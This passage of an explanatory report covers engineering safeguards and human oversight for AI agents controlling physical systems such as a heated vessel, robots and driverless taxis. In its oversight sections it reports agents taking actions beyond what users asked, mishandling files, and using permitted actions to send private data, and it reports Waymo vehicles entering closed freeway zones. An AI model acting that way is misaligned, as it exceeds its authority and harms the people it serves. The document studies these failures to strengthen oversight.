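The heater can heat the contents by at most 1.5°C a minute, so the rule has no effect below 75°C. At 85°C, the rule cuts a request for 1.2°C a minute to 0.5 and leaves a request for 0.3 unchanged. Even at the fastest permitted rate, the contents would take ten minutes to go from 85 to 88.2°C and would never reach 90. If the rule used 86 instead of 90, it would keep the vessel below its trip point.

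This guarantee depends on accurate readings and a correct model of the equipment. If the sensor shows 80°C when the contents are at 88°C, the rule permits heating at 1°C a minute and the vessel passes 90°C within a few minutes. The rule also assumes that the heating rate changes at once, which it doesn't in this vessel, so engineers would apply the rule to the temperature expected in two minutes. The program also has to update the limit more often than every ten minutes. If it updated every 12 minutes, heating at 0.5°C a minute from 85°C would bring the vessel to 91°C by the next update. A larger value of a lets the agent work closer to the temperature limit but requires faster updates. A barrier function is therefore a good way to avoid setting off the trip, but the vessel still needs one.

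### How far a person must be from a robot

A robot that works near people without a fence needs a protective distance, so that it can stop before a person reaches it. The calculation allows for both of them moving towards each other:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + margin

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. With steady braking, the braking distance is half the speed times the stopping time, or 0.15 metres. The margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands is 0.2 metres.

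1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres

If an AI vision model has to notice the person first and takes one more second, the distance becomes:

1.6 × 1.4 + 1 × 1.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 3.69 metres

The extra 2.6 metres is how much closer the two get in one second. A slow AI model in the stopping chain can therefore use up most of the floor space that removing the fence was meant to save. If a fast conventional sensor triggers the stop instead, the same model could plan the robot's work without affecting the distance.

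*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a formula with these terms from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now includes parts of that specification. The formulas are in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is the source to use for exact terms and margins when sizing a real workspace.

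The distance also changes as equipment wears. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), reactions become 0.06 seconds slower, the brakes weaken and the sensor readings become less certain. The required distance grows by almost a metre, to 2.86 metres, and the brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person 2 metres away was far enough away before these changes but is now too close.

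Cautious rules can make a robot very slow. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm working near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. Under a standard speed rule, which assumes the person keeps walking at a constant speed, the arm completed 41 laps of its task. With a barrier function that also accounted for the person's acceleration, it completed 994, but it strayed from its path, which could make it hit something else. A second version cut the average path error by 63%. If this version finds no safe command, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

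### When switching off is not safe

Braking to a halt works for an arm bolted to a ceiling, but a walking humanoid falls over without power. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, studied this problem with a Unitree G1 robot that carried cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, guarded the open side. Everything up to the stop signal used established safety components. In an ordinary machine, the last step would be a pair of contactors that cut the power. In a Siemens reference design, these have a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The humanoid instead relies on its own balancing software for the last step, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

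The robot's protection thus depends on the software that moves it. Stopping too abruptly can also knock it over, and if it has one foot in the air, it has to finish the step before it can stop. In 12 trials that cut its communications, the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in one stop out of five.

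The slow stop also increases the distance needed between the robot and people. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the 1.5-metre width of the workspace. Until someone can certify the balancing software, the sensible choices are to keep people well out of reach or to use a robot on a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

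A ventilator has to keep running, so if an agent that adjusts its settings fails, the ventilator should return to the last settings a clinician approved and sound an alarm. It has to store those settings itself, since the network may have failed too. The approved settings become less suitable as the patient's condition changes, so they are safe only for a limited time. Many ventilators have a valve that opens to room air if the machine stops, but that helps only patients who can breathe for themselves. Other patients need someone to arrive within minutes with a hand-operated bag.

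Some chemical reactions produce heat, and produce it faster as they get hotter. Suppose a reaction warms a reactor by 0.5°C a minute at 85°C, this rate doubles with every 10°C rise, and cooling water can remove 1°C a minute. Below 95°C the water can cool the reactor, but above 95°C the temperature keeps rising whatever the operator does. If a blocked filter halves the cooling, this limit falls to 85°C. Cutting all power could make things worse by stopping the water pump and the stirrer that carries heat to the cooled walls.

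This affects the vessel too, because its contents may start to produce heat in the upper 80s. Its trip may then have to open a cooling valve as well as cut the heater, and the valve should be one that opens when it loses power. The reliability calculation has to include the valve, the pump and the water supply. If the cooling fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the trip can't meet its target of 1 failure in 4,000, even if the contactors never fail.

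### Whether AI belongs inside a safety function

AI has so far been kept outside the safety function. According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI inside one. A conventional trip has a written specification, such as "cut the power at 86°C", which engineers can compare with the program line by line. A learned model's specification is implicit in its training data, so nobody can review its behaviour in the same way.

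Lundteigen also describes a precedent that supports using AI for safety. When PLCs arrived in the 1980s, many engineers objected to using them for safety because software was less transparent than relays and its faults could go unnoticed for years. The industry then developed ways to specify and check safety software, and safety PLCs are now standard. AI could also detect dangers that are hard to write rules for. For example, a vision model can often tell a person from a crate, which a light curtain can't do.

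The precedent applies only in part, because engineers could read PLC programs from the start, even before they trusted them. The question to settle is whether other evidence can replace a human-readable specification. Such evidence is more likely to be enough for a vision model that answers one narrow question than for an LLM that reasons about a whole plant.

Standards bodies are moving towards limited acceptance of AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, which is the vessel's arrangement. It sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known yet for Class III. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, in BSI's *Functional safety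 of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, would cover Class I, and also Class II if it meets extra requirements in a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It would not cover Class III, which today would probably include an LLM that makes safety decisions. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. One part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft in April 2026.

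Most of the test results here concern conventional protection around a controller, so they are not evidence for a learned safety filter. Jäger and colleagues' robot had a learned controller, but verified controllers protected it, and Parma and colleagues derived their filter from equations. Ding and colleagues describe one learned monitor, which predicts whether a humanoid can still stop without falling and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. They point out that it gives a probability, not a certifiable guarantee. Wan and colleagues show by calculation that a filter's average accuracy can also be misleading if the agent behind it retries.

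An operator can still benefit from a learned detector by allowing it to request a stop but never to cancel or delay one. Ding and colleagues do something similar with their robot's obstacle detection, which can stop the robot but is not counted as protection in the safety calculation. If such a detector misses a person, the light curtain still works as before. False alarms on a conveyor only waste production time, but a humanoid may fall each time it stops unnecessarily.

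## Gathering enough evidence to remove approval

The failure rates of the vessel's agent, gateway and trip are so far assumptions. The operator has to measure them before the agent acts without a person approving each command, but some would take thousands of years to measure directly.

### Six stages

An operator can remove approval in stages. The rules in the last column are examples for the vessel. The operator should set such rules before each stage begins, because a disappointing result is tempting to accept after months of work.

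| Stage | What it can show | What it misses | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the agent receives last year's recorded readings | Whether its commands make sense on real, untidy data | How the vessel would have responded | Engineers can explain every command that differs by more than 3°C from the operators' choice |
| Simulation: a software model of the vessel responds to the agent | How the agent copes with faults too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator leaves out | 3,000 simulated faults with no dangerous command past the gateway |
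| Shadow mode: the agent receives live readings, but its commands are only recorded | How it handles late or missing data | The effects of its own commands | 20,000 commands, none dangerous |
| Approval of every action | How the real vessel responds | Mistakes that the approver also overlooks | 40,000 more commands, none dangerous, including those the approver rejected |
| Autonomy in a narrow operating domain: one product, 70–80°C, an operator on site | How often people have to step in | Other products, night shifts and rare events | A year in which the agent causes no trip and engineers can explain every intervention |
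| Wider autonomy | Whether the record holds in new conditions | Whatever has not happened yet | One new condition at a time, each starting again at an earlier stage |

Replay doesn't show how the vessel would respond to the agent's choices. Suppose the operators set 76°C one morning last year, and the agent chooses 80°C from the same readings. The next recorded temperature still comes from a vessel heading for 76°C. Because the vessel seems not to respond, the agent may then request more heat than it would in real operation. Shadow mode has the same problem, since the live vessel follows the operators' commands.

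A simulator does respond to the agent, but engineers first have to check that it reproduces recorded batches they did not use to build it. Deepu Talla, who runs the robotics business at NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, considers simulation close enough to reality to test many robots that navigate or handle rigid objects, according to EE World. Simulating a vessel of reacting chemicals is a different problem. The operator has many records from 75°C and probably none from 88°C, so the simulator is least reliable at 88°C, where an error would matter most.

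While a person approves each command, a rejected command still counts against the agent, because nobody will be there to reject it once approval is removed. An approver who accepts almost everything adds little evidence that the agent can work safely without approval.

The Yokkaichi plant removed approval in similar steps. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

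### The rule of three

A long run without a failure shows that failures are rare, and a simple formula gives how rare. If each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about:

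3 / n

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were higher than this, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

The trip is designed on the assumption that at most 0.4 dangerous commands a year get past the gateway. To show this by observation alone, the operator needs 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years, or 600,000 commands, without a dangerous one getting through. If one does, the total rises to about 12 years.

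The true rate also has to be well below the target for the test to have a good chance of succeeding. If an average of 0.4 dangerous commands a year got through, the chance of going 7.5 years without one would be only 5%. At a tenth of that rate, it would be 74%.

The vessel's final target is one toxic release in 10,000 years, for which the wait is 30,000 years. A company with 100 identical vessels would still have to wait 300 years.

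### Testing each layer separately

The operator can avoid most of this wait because a release requires several failures at once. Each layer then needs only a modest claim:

| Claim | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| The agent sends at most 4 dangerous commands a year | 60,000 commands, or nine months |
| The gateway lets through at most 1 in 10 of them | 30 dangerous commands, fed to the gateway on purpose |
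| The trip fails on at most 1 demand in 4,000 | 12,000 demands |

Multiplying the three gives 4 × 1/10 × 1/4,000 = 0.0001 releases a year, which is the target. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold is at least 85%.

The first claim is hard to establish because an agent that really sends four dangerous commands a year will almost certainly send one within nine months. If the operator counts four in a full year, the 95% upper limit is about nine a year, more than twice the rate the trip is designed for. The operator then has to improve the agent, keep approval in place and count for longer, or build a better trip.

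The trip's 12,000 tests also need careful interpretation. Technicians could run one a minute and finish in under nine days, but tests on new equipment reveal little about contacts that weld together after two years. The previous section's calculation, based on component fault rates and six-monthly tests, is better evidence.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a single mistake, such as a bad calibration, defeats both the gateway and the trip once in 1,000 years while the agent is requesting too much heat. That alone would cause ten times as many releases as the target allows, and all three layers could still pass their tests. Ruling it out by observation would again take 30,000 years. The operator has to rule it out by design, using the separation described in the previous section, and then keep checking that the layers stay separate.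 Such systems should also be kept simple because, according to Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation*, engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact, and in ways that are easy to model.

### The classic limits

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to reveal a failure in a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

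Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because each further gain in reliability takes more testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as engineers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Making it 3.7 times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much testing in total.

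Butler and Finelli also questioned whether separately written programs fail independently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the safety standard behind the trip's SIL, describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate with statistical tests.

Slow systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could replace the million years. They warned that this was optimistic, because tests of slow systems usually take longer and somebody has to determine whether each answer is right.

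The vessel's agent makes only ten decisions an hour. If it needs five seconds for each in a simulator, one copy can issue 600,000 commands in 35 days, and 1,000 copies would cover 30,000 years of operation in less than five months. But a simulator that is wrong about how long the jacket stays hot would repeat the same error in all 2.4 billion commands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and argue that once faster computers make testing quick, confidence depends on whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

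### How earlier evidence shortens the wait

The rule of three leaves out what the operator knew before the test began. An operator who has finished simulation and shadow mode already knows a good deal, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims.

Suppose engineers believe the gateway lets through an average of either 0.04 or 2 dangerous commands a year, and after the earlier stages they give the higher rate a 10% chance. The chance of a year with none getting through is 96% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate. If no dangerous command gets through for a year, the chance of the higher rate falls from 10% to 1.5% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Engineers who started at 50% would still be at 12% after one such year, and would reach 2% after two.

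Both waits are much shorter than 7.5 years. The example is generous, though, because it excludes rates in between, such as 0.5 a year, and somebody has to defend the starting figure of 10%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that even combined evidence would fall short of what some critical systems needed, often by several orders of magnitude. In a later article, they say that no single limit applies to all software. For a new system, they suggest setting a less strict target at first and openly deciding whether society accepts the risk.

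Near misses help because they are more common than accidents. At the assumed error rate, the vessel's agent sends about 80 wrong commands a year, or seven a month, and only four a year are dangerous. Fourteen wrong commands in one month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so an operator who counts that many has reason to act long before anything reaches the trip. But estimating accidents from near misses requires a stable ratio between the two, and the vessel's ratio of one dangerous command in every 20 wrong ones could change with the next model.

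### Driverless taxis

A fleet gathers evidence much faster than one vessel, which makes driverless taxis the best-measured case of AI acting around people without approval. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas, about 50 million of them in the last three months. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets:

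| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where it drives most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

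An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

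These results are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which is more than Waymo's total. Estimating the number of severe crashes from the number of minor ones is unreliable here, because the ratio differs between human drivers and Waymo. About 1 in 18 injury crashes is serious for human drivers, compared with about 1 in 60 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, but there were about three. For another machine, the same method could just as easily underestimate serious crashes.

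Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo is compared with average human drivers, who include distracted people in old cars, so some of its advantage may come from automatic emergency braking and not from better driving. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that combined safety figures can serve as publicity and understate rare situations and minor incidents. IIHS adds that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates, and its president considers the federal data too weak to monitor a large expansion.

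Koopman's objection proved relevant on freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out. Waymo began freeway service in 2025 and paused it in May 2026 after its vehicles drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to deal with the problem. On 5 November three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions.

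Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. The good record on city streets still stands, but it gave little information about closed freeway lanes. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. After the incidents, Waymo went back a stage. It halted driverless freeway trips nationwide and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 20 November the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

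### How many nines a robot needs

Engineers often express reliability in "nines", where two nines means 99% and three means 99.9%. Talla told an industry conference that a warehouse robot needs two or three nines, a self-driving vehicle six to eight, and a surgical robot about 15. The order makes sense because the consequences of failure are worse for each successive machine. But EE World's account doesn't give a unit for the figures, so they can't serve as targets.

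The number of nines depends on the unit. Waymo's record for injury crashes is six nines per mile, five per five-mile trip, and eight per second of driving at 20 miles an hour. The number also depends on what counts as a failure. Human drivers have five nines per mile for injury crashes but six for serious-injury crashes, so they would already meet the lower end of Talla's range if the target counted only serious injuries.

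No one could test whether surgery achieves fifteen nines of reliability. If the figure refers to whole operations, it would allow about one failure in three million years, assuming 300 million operations a year worldwide. Littlewood and Strigini took almost the opposite view, writing that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk because human surgery fails fairly often.

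A warehouse robot that makes 1,000 trips a day with two nines (99%) reliability fails ten times a day. That may be acceptable if the robot stops and waits for help when it fails, but not if it hits a person. A usable target for the vessel would specify the failure, the period and the equipment: "the gateway lets through fewer than 0.4 commands a year that would take the vessel's contents above 90°C".

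### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It combines tests, calculations and design reviews, none of which would be sufficient alone. Waymo uses one to judge whether its software is ready, then uses crash statistics to check that judgment. According to Waymo (2026), the company conducts a formal safety review before deployment on public roads and has published its acceptance criteria.

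To build a safety case, engineers state one main claim and break it into smaller claims that would together make it true. They attach evidence to each, then look for ways the claim could be false despite the evidence. Someone who did not build the system should also do this last step, because its builders are likely to repeat their own assumptions.

For the vessel, the main claim might be: "While this version of the agent sets temperatures between 60 and 85°C for product A, a toxic release will happen less than once in 10,000 years." An outline of the case would look like this:

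| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The contents are safe below 90°C, and the trip keeps them there | Laboratory tests of product A and a heating test at full power | A new ingredient or a stronger heater |
| The agent sends at most 4 dangerous commands a year | Records from shadow mode and the approval stage | A higher count |
| The gateway stops at least 9 in 10 | Tests with mistakes the agent has actually made | A kind of mistake that it accepts |
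| The trip fails on at most 1 demand in 4,000 | Component fault rates and six-monthly test records | A failed test |
| No single fault defeats both the gateway and the trip | Wiring and network drawings, and separate calibration records | A shared instrument or connection |
| The operator will notice if any of this changes | Alarms for version changes, sensor disagreement and unusual counts | An alarm that nobody answers |

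A manager can use the last column to tell when to withdraw the agent's authority, without waiting for an accident. Weak cases usually show up there too, because a claim that no observation could overturn is probably too vague to be useful.

A certificate can support a claim about a system, but it can't replace the full evidence and argument for that claim. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of the safety standard IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system.

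### What makes old evidence invalid

All this evidence applies to one agent in one plant. The table shows how the operator can retest after four common changes. Regulators in some industries have their own rules on updates, which a later section covers.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | How to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent's error rate and the gateway's ability to catch its errors | Replay, simulation and shadow mode, then approval of every action until the new count meets the old rule |
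| Changed prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The same, because one sentence can affect every decision | Replay and simulation in full, then shadow mode; return to approval if the commands differ in ways engineers did not intend |
| New product | The safe temperature, the simulator and all the limits | Repeat the hazard analysis and laboratory tests, reset the trip if necessary, and approve every command for the first batches |
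| Sensor drift | Every decision based on the wrong readings | Recalibrate with a different instrument, then replay the affected period with corrected readings |

The evidence for the trip still applies after the model or prompt changes, but retesting the agent can take nine months, and suppliers often release new models faster than that. An operator who accepted every update would never leave the approval stage. Operators do better with a contract that keeps one version available for years, and by skipping most updates. When a new version is worth having, engineers can run both versions on the same 80,000 recorded situations and review only the commands that differ. If 2% differ, they review 1,600. This finds new mistakes quickly but misses any that both versions make.

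Changes can also happen without notice, for example if a supplier adjusts a model it hosts but keeps the same name. To detect them, the operator can run a fixed set of test situations every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. An LLM's answers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the operator needs to have run each situation several times before the change to know how much variation is normal.

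Sensor drift is harder to notice because no software has changed. If one of the vessel's two sensors drifts by 0.1°C a month, the gateway's 2°C check won't trigger for 20 months. A monthly plot of the difference between the two sensors' readings would show the trend much sooner. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays at zero, so the operator also needs regular readings from a separate thermometer.

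A repair is also a change, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one can make a program less safe, with no limit on how much. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 because its taxis had been passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, the US road safety regulator began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

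Waiting to see whether a fault recurs is a slow way to check a repair. If the fault used to appear four times a year, it takes 18 months without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that the repair has at least halved its rate. Engineers can learn much more quickly by recreating the conditions in which the fault appeared, such as a parked bus on a test track or a simulated stirrer failure, and running the repaired system through many variations of them. They should also repeat older tests, in case the repair has broken something that used to work.

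## Deciding what people must still do

The vessel's safety case fails if nobody answers an alarm. Before the agent acts without approval, the operator therefore has to decide who will answer alarms and how quickly, and what else people must do.

Five tasks remain under minimal oversight. The times below are assumptions for the heated vessel.

| Task | Time available | Information needed | Skill needed |
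|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Days, before start-up and after every change | Hazard analysis, laboratory tests, counts of refused commands | Process engineering, and the standing to refuse a production target |
| Answering exceptions | Minutes | What the agent requested, why the gateway refused it, and a reading from a separate instrument | Diagnosis |
| Stopping | Seconds | A clear warning and a known safe state | One practised action |
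| Recovering by hand | Minutes to hours | Temperature, cooling, and what is already in the batch | Manual control |
| Investigating | Days, but someone must save the records at once | Logs from the agent, gateway, PLC and trip | Knowledge of both the process and the software |

A supervisor who is recovering one vessel by hand cannot answer exceptions from the others at the same time, so the staffing plan needs a second person for recovery.

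*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Formal power may not be enough. The Yokkaichi operators could switch off the AI, but several phoned a colleague first to ask whether they were allowed to. A plant can avoid that delay with a written rule that any operator may stop the agent without asking.

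### Whether a person should approve every adjustment

Some argue that requiring constant approval does more harm than good. Leading manufacturers see a risk in the delay when a person must approve every small adjustment in a fast, safety-critical plant, according to a January 2026 report by the research firm ARC Advisory Group, cited by the industrial technology site IIoT World. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026), published by ISM, a trade body for supply managers, adds that people who must sign off on every minor deviation start "approving by reflex".

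Software users already behave this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

CISA and its partner agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They argue that people who take part in decisions supply context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies.

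An experiment with 113 people gives some support to both sides. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these, even though the session took only about 11 minutes. But they blocked the other 60%, which would have gone ahead if nobody had been asked. The 40% includes some harmless actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Few let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

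Much of the disagreement depends on how much time the process allows for a response. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, people can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

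A person therefore can't approve each movement of a robot arm, but can easily check an order for boxes that will take five days to arrive. The vessel's temperature changes over minutes, so a short wait for approval would do little harm. But if a plant has 30 such vessels and each one's agent sends 10 commands an hour, somebody has to approve a command every 12 seconds.

### One supervisor for 30 vessels

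Suppose the plant stops approving commands and has one supervisor who handles exceptions. Each vessel raises 0.2 exceptions an hour, or one for every 50 commands, so 30 vessels raise six an hour. The supervisor takes five minutes on average to resolve one, so they could handle 12 an hour.

A simple queue model gives the time from the alarm to the resolution, including any wait while the supervisor deals with earlier exceptions:

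mean time = 60 / (12 − 6) = 10 minutes

Now suppose a stuck valve lets hot fluid into one vessel's jacket. The trip cuts the heater's power at 86°C, but the contents keep warming by 0.5°C a minute. The supervisor has eight minutes to get the cooling working before they reach 90°C. In this model, the share of exceptions that take longer than t minutes is e^(−t/mean), which gives:

e^(−8/10) = 0.45

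The supervisor would be too late for such a fault 45% of the time. The result changes quickly with the number of vessels:

| Vessels | Exceptions per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Mean time to resolution | Resolved after more than 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 6 minutes | 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 33% | 7.5 minutes | 34% |
| 30 | 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 45% |
| 40 | 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 59% |
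| 50 | 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 77% |
| 60 | 12 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

With 30 vessels, the supervisor is idle half the time. A manager who looks only at workload might add ten more vessels, which would raise the share of late responses to 59%.

Hiring a second supervisor for the 30 vessels would cut the share of exceptions resolved late to 22%, but no number of supervisors could bring it below 20%, because one exception in five takes more than eight minutes to resolve even if somebody starts at once. Better screens and training would help more if they cut the average handling time from five minutes to three, because a single supervisor would then be late on 15% of exceptions.

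None of these figures is good enough when the risk is a toxic release, so the plant needs a cooling valve that opens automatically. The same supervisor would be adequate for a slower process. If a fault left an hour to respond, only about 1 exception in 400 would take too long.

The model assumes that exceptions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the supervisor takes them in order, and that most are quick but a few take much longer than five minutes. If every exception took exactly five minutes, about a third would miss the eight-minute limit instead of 45%. The model also assumes the supervisor has no other duties and never takes a break.

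The most doubtful assumption is that exceptions occur independently. If a brief power cut raised exceptions in ten vessels at once, the last would not be resolved for about 50 minutes. The operator should therefore also plan for the worst cluster of alarms that one cause could produce.

### Why supervisors miss things

Bainbridge's main irony is that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves people the parts designers could not automate. Operators go for long periods with little chance to use their skills, then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

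Watching a screen is a poor use of a human supervisor. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they mean. An alarm has to call the supervisor, and a separate check has to confirm that the alarm works.

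An alarm also doesn't give the supervisor an understanding of the process. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor with eight minutes to deal with a vessel has to act with much less knowledge of the plant's current state.

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A vague approval prompt makes this easier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers who supervised an office agent. Half the requests were unsafe, and many of these looked harmless unless the volunteer knew what the agent had done earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private.

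| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

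For the vessel, an exception screen should therefore show the limit, the exact command, the steps that led to it and the likely result. A supervisor can judge the command better from "The agent stopped the stirrer four minutes ago and now requests 80°C; part of the contents may be hotter than the sensor shows" than from "Agent requests 80°C". Such detailed screens take longer to read. At the speeds in the experiment, approving all 300 commands an hour from 30 vessels would keep 1.4 people busy with the simplest screen and 2.8 with the best.

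Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for categories of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, but when the agent asked about actions outside its task, they approved 67% of them. People in all the groups reported having a lot of control, so a supervisor's confidence is weak evidence that supervision works.

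#### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false or trivial alarms start to ignore them or respond without thinking. Ward staff do this when most alarms from a patient warning score are false. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI also distract operators and can cause further mistakes.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, each worked with one of four levels of support. Some had an AI assistant that spotted problems early and suggested steps. In two simpler faults, they reacted and recovered faster than people who had the same screens but no assistant.

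The third fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes while a colleague in the plant supposedly repaired the cooling. The AI assistant brought no clear benefit in this case. Prioritising the alarms reduced errors compared with no support, but the researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so this result needs repeating. An operator should still prioritise the alarms before buying an assistant, because prioritising is simpler and the assistant helped least in the hardest case.

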